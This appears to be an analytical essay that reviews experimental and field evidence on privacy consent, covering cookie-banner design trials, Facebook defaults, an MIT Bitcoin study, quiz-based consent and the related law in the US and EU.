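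Accepting a wide audience on a page that keeps privacy out of view does not show that a person places little value on privacy, since even people who care about it may not look closely. Svirsky (2025) offers evidence from an experiment in which participants decided whether to share their Facebook profile with a survey-taker in return for a higher payment. Even people who were willing to pay for privacy gave their data away for little money when they could avoid seeing the consequences.

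To show that a setting is worse, researchers need a standard that does not depend on the choice itself. One solution is to give participants a set of preferences to follow. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Active Online Choices* (2021) reports three randomised trials, each with about 2,000 participants, that compared new designs for privacy and personalisation settings with a control. The trials tested whether participants could match the settings to a fictional person's preferences, so there was a right answer. This method can identify a design that stops people from carrying out a known wish. It is less useful for studying frames that change the wish itself, and participants have nothing personal at stake.

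Another solution is to ask users what settings they want and compare those with the settings they have. Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 541 people about settings on six social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *Click Here for Confusion* describes the result as an industry-wide mismatch between default settings and user preferences. LinkedIn was a partial exception. Its defaults exposed as much as those of other platforms, but users objected less to letting others see their profiles and connections because they used the site professionally.

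The LinkedIn result supports part of the objection, since the same wide audience can suit a person on one service but not on another. An experiment could account for this by recording each participant's preferred audience before showing them any framing. But asking about privacy first might change the choice the researchers wanted to observe.

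## Field evidence and the case against relying on consent

The experiments on notices and settings mostly took place in surveys, but researchers can study cookie banners in ordinary use. Websites use these pop-ups to request permission to store small files that let them, and often advertisers, track visitors. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners people saw as they browsed the web.

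### Cookie banners in everyday browsing

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, an online research panel, and obtained usable data from 563 of them. Each installed a Chrome extension that replaced a website's own banner, or added one where there was none, and passed the participant's choice on to the site whenever it could. Participants visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as they liked for a week. On each new site, the extension could show one of six banner designs, picked at random.

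The neutral design had visible buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all non-essential ones and opening a settings menu. Participants accepted all cookies 65 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 61 percent of the time in their own browsing. Critics of notice and consent have to take into account that people often agree to tracking even when the design doesn't steer them.

Hiding a button behind the settings menu affected choices much more than changing the banner's appearance. Hiding "reject all" cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points from 24 percent on the assigned sites, and by 9.4 points from 14 percent in ordinary browsing. About half of the lost rejections became acceptances. Hiding "accept all" reduced acceptances by more than 40 points in both settings, and in ordinary browsing most of those users closed the banner instead. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance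 by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, and greying out the other buttons had no measurable additional effect.

These results support the claim that choice architecture changes upstream choices, but they do not directly test the 2013 and 2019 findings. Farronato and colleagues left out persuasive wording because it would have required too many versions, and they did not study misdirection or comparisons with earlier levels of protection.

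An extra click also differs from a frame because it takes time. Opening the settings menu took about four seconds, worth about four cents at the average US wage of $36 an hour. A person who values refusing one site's cookies at less than that is sensible to give up. The result conflicts with the normative account only if people value refusing at more than that, and their clicks alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

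Defaults are harder to defend as a reflection of what users want. In ordinary browsing, participants closed the neutral banner without choosing 22 percent of the time, and they did so more often as the week went on. Most US websites treat closing the banner as acceptance, but 52.2 percent of participants thought it meant rejection and only 21.7 percent thought it meant acceptance. (A later passage in the paper reverses these figures, apparently by mistake.)

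Data from Facebook cover a longer period. *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2021) reports that 86 percent of users in one university network publicly showed their date of birth in 2005, but only 22 percent did in 2009. Users can therefore become more careful over several years. Facebook then changed the default visibility of some profile fields. According to the *Science* review by Acquisti and colleagues, the share of profiles publicly showing a high school roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010. Birthdays, whose default did not change, did not become public again in the same way.

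### Reassurance about the wrong risk

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker studied a 2014 project that offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 in Bitcoin, a digital currency whose transactions appear on a public ledger. Half of the 3,108 students who signed up saw extra text about encryption. The encryption protected only the message in which a student submitted her wallet address, not her later transactions. The researchers expected the text to make students more careful.

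Instead, students who saw it were 3.8 percentage points less likely to keep their wallets separate from their bank accounts, a step that would have made their spending harder for the government to trace. Use of services that disguise transactions fell from 2.3 percent to a little over 1 percent. There was no clear change in whether students withheld their phone number and address from the wallet company. Athey and colleagues call these results "only suggestive", which is fair given how few students used the disguising services.

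The order of the wallets on the page had a clearer effect. When a wallet run like a bank account came first, 78 percent of students chose one of that type, compared with 65 percent when it did not. Telling students about each wallet's privacy strengths and weaknesses reduced this effect only slightly. Order mattered more here than in the cookie experiment, perhaps because few students knew the wallets, whereas most people have seen "accept" and "reject" buttons many times.

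### What better banners would be worth

Farronato and colleagues used the cookie choices to estimate how well off users would be under different rules. Their model sorts users into acceptors (45 percent), rejectors (18 percent) and discerners (37 percent), who have a weaker preference for accepting than acceptors do and are more willing to customise. It puts a dollar value on the nuisance of an extra click by valuing the time at the user's hourly income. Only the differences between rows in the table are meaningful, because the model has no natural zero.

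| Rule (dollars per user per week) | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US banner: "reject" hidden, closing means accept | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| EU norm: all buttons visible, closing means reject | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Best banner: all buttons visible, closing means accept | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Best banner, and users know the default | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
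| Accept on every site, no choice | 5.81 | 6.94 | 0.37 | 7.01 |
| Reject on every site, no choice | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
| One choice in the browser for every site | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Replacing the typical US banner with the best one is worth about $0.60 a week to the average user. Letting her choose once in her browser is worth about $3.70 more, even if she already understands the banner's default. Most of that further gain is saved time. Banners take about six and a half minutes a week (7.34 seconds each on 53 sites), which is worth roughly $4.

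The results in the table don't fully support either side of the debate. Accepting on every site, with no choice, beats the best banner by almost $3 on average, and rejecting on every site beats it by about $2. Asking for consent site by site therefore looks worse than not asking, but mainly because it wastes users' time. For most users, little of the gain from not being asked comes from better privacy. Rejectors are the exception, since they would be $4.66 a week worse off under universal acceptance than under universal rejection.

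The dollar amounts are probably too high. The model assumes a banner on every site, although Americans see fewer, and it derives hourly pay from household income, which overstates the pay of anyone who lives with another earner. It also assumes that choices on a clear banner reveal what users want, which conflicts with the behavioural account, and it leaves out what firms can infer about one person from another's data. The ranking is more reliable, because users would have to deal with each banner in 0.64 seconds for the best banner to match a single browser setting.

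People willing to install a browser extension for researchers may also mind tracking less than others. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a revised version of the paper, adds a follow-up survey of the original participants, a separate US sample and a European one. The three groups had similar privacy attitudes and preferences about consent. This is somewhat reassuring, but a survey measures only hypothetical choices.

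### The argument for baseline protection

Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein argue that the law should not leave privacy to individual consent. Adjerid was not an author of their *Science* review, though the argument draws on research he shared in. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Presentation changes what people choose and disclose, even when the consequences stay the same. The experiments support this well for privacy settings. The evidence is more mixed for comparisons with earlier protection, because the German replication found no effect on actual disclosure.
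2. People may understand a notice and still not act on it. The misdirection result supports this, although it comes mainly from students at one university.
3. People do not make up for a revealing setting by disclosing less. The 2019 experiments are consistent with this but do not establish it.
4. Firms that profit from data design the screens and use them to collect more. Laboratory experiments cannot establish this, so the argument needs evidence about firms. Farronato and colleagues cite an audit in which hidden options were the most common manipulation in cookie banners.
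5. Consent obtained in this way is poor evidence that a person wants her data used. Here the argument needs a further premise about which choices reveal what people want.
6. The law should provide baseline protection that does not depend on informed choice. This depends on a judgement that privacy is worth protecting and a prediction that regulators can set a baseline that does more good than harm.

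Step 5 is the most open to dispute. Athey and colleagues point out that their results support two opposite policies. Perhaps small inconveniences and distractions pull people away from what they really want, in which case they need protection beyond notice and consent. Or perhaps people exaggerate their concern in surveys, where doing so has no consequences, and their behaviour is a better guide to what they want.

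Acquisti and colleagues acknowledge the value judgement in step 6 by making their conclusion conditional on the goal of protecting privacy adequately, which they say they share. They give the fair information practices, a set of principles that goes back to the 1973 committee, as an example of a baseline. Part of their proposal would therefore revive the duties on reliability and fixed purposes that the FTC dropped in 2000.

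The 2021 essay adds an economic argument that does not depend on framing. A careful consumer may have no good alternative to a service that everyone she knows uses, and each further degree of protection takes more effort. When users began blocking ordinary cookies, the advertising industry developed "flash" cookies, and later device fingerprinting, which recognises a computer or phone by its characteristics. If this account is right, even a consumer unaffected by framing would struggle to protect her privacy.

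The essay calls transparency and control "important components" of privacy management and notes that they reduce customers' distrust when their data are vulnerable, but it argues that they are not sufficient.

How much users would lose under a baseline depends on what it contains. By the cookie estimates, the average user would be $1.65 a week worse off if tracking were rejected for everyone than if she could choose. Rules on security or on how long firms keep data would conflict much less with users' choices, since few people want their data stored carelessly. A baseline made up of such rules is therefore easier to justify than a ban on practices that many users accept.

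### Whether more information would help

Cofone draws nearly the opposite lesson from people's behaviour and favours more transparency. To test whether uncertainty explains why people give data away, Cofone offered 357 people a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more details about the website, and the voucher arrived on the same day either way. Someone worried about giving in to temptation should pay to commit early to the private option, while someone who lacks information should pay to wait.

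When waiting cost $1, 14.4 percent of participants waited. When choosing at once cost $1, 10 percent immediately took the private voucher. Because these shares are close, Cofone relies more on comparisons with the control group, in which neither option cost extra and 21.8 percent waited. The share who waited rose to 60.8 percent when choosing at once cost $1, but fell only to 14.4 percent when waiting cost $1.

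The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Few people in the control group waited, so few could stop waiting. When choosing immediately cost more, anyone who wanted another dollar also had a reason to wait, whether or not they were uncertain. And 78 percent of the control group chose immediately, although waiting was free and came with a promise of more information. Cofone suggests that some wanted to get the decision over with. That may be true, but such people are unlikely to read a longer notice.

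The experiment compared uncertainty with temptation. It did not test notices or framing, and Cofone acknowledges that it does not rule out other biases. More information would not have helped the students in the misdirection experiment, who already knew who would read their answers. Some of Cofone's other proposals would still be useful if notices fail. Detailed disclosures to regulators and auditors do not depend on consumers reading them, and a right to have data erased lets people reverse a choice they made without thinking.

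### Slowing people down

Another reply is that consent would work if firms had to show that people understood what they were agreeing to. Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tried this with 293 parents of children aged three to eight. The parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning website in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

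Only 17.4 percent of those who read plain text passed at the first attempt, after a median of 10 seconds' reading. Adding slides that stayed on screen for at least five seconds each raised the pass rate to 41.7 percent and the median reading time to 70 seconds. The pass rate was 30.6 percent for a highlighted policy split into timed sections and 14.5 percent for timed sections with explanatory notes. Pass rates differed overall (p = .015), but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable difference was between the slides and the timed sections with notes. Average scores did not differ significantly. The improvement over plain text is therefore promising but not established.

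In three formats, parents who failed had to review the policy and try again. Between 18 and 34 percent of them then passed, depending on the format. In the format with timed sections, notes and a second attempt, 43.6 percent of parents said the process felt like a burden, compared with 17.4 percent for plain text.

In the three formats that let parents consent whatever their quiz score, 97.3 percent of those who failed the quiz agreed to the policy. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that people can click to agree without understanding. The pass rates and consent rates they report imply that 31 of the 32 parents who passed in those formats also agreed, so understanding the policy seems to have made almost no difference to the decision. But parents who passed may have differed from the rest in other ways, and many parents may have found the terms acceptable, particularly as they were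 only role-playing a parent's decision about whether to use the site.

The students in the 2013 misdirection experiment would probably have passed a quiz and then answered the sensitive questions just as freely, since poor comprehension was not the problem. A quiz could still help by directing attention back to the risk just before the decision. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and asking participants, immediately before the sensitive questions, who will read their answers. Ma and colleagues measured understanding and consent but not later disclosure, so their results do not show whether this would work.

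The time this method takes also limits how widely people could use it. If the slides add a minute per policy, a person who visits 53 sites a week would spend almost an hour on them. That may be reasonable for decisions about a child's data or medical records, but hardly for every cookie banner.

### Adjerid's hospital study

The best evidence that transparency and choice can do some good comes from Adjerid's own dissertation. One chapter examines how hospitals' adoption of technology was affected by privacy regulation that gave consumers both. Earlier work had suggested that such regulation hinders adoption, but Adjerid found evidence that it can help, possibly by easing the privacy concerns that stand in the way.

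This is a good reason not to abolish consent requirements, but the study measured what hospitals adopted, not how well they protected data. Rules can reassure people without making them safer, as the encryption text at MIT seems to have done. Adjerid accepts both findings and concludes that transparency and choice may help technology spread while consumers' privacy risks persist or even grow.

### Where the law stood in late 2025

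Farronato and colleagues described the law as of October 2025. The European Union's Digital Services Act prohibited manipulative design, and its Artificial Intelligence Act also regulated choice architecture. National data protection authorities still disagreed about what closing a cookie banner means. Those in France and Luxembourg treated it as refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treated it as indecision.

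The United States had no federal privacy law requiring consent for cookies. The FTC had acted against Epic Games and Amazon over designs that led people into accidental purchases or obstructed cancellation. California, Colorado and Connecticut had banned manipulative designs intended to increase data collection.

US states had also moved toward browser-level choice. Twelve state privacy laws required companies to respect Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends to every site its user visits. Do Not Track, an earlier signal that the White House had promoted in 2012, relied on voluntary compliance and is now defunct. Global Privacy Control mainly covers the sale and sharing of a person's data, so it is narrower than the browser setting in the welfare estimates. People also still have to choose a browser or extension that sends the signal and, in some cases, turn it on.
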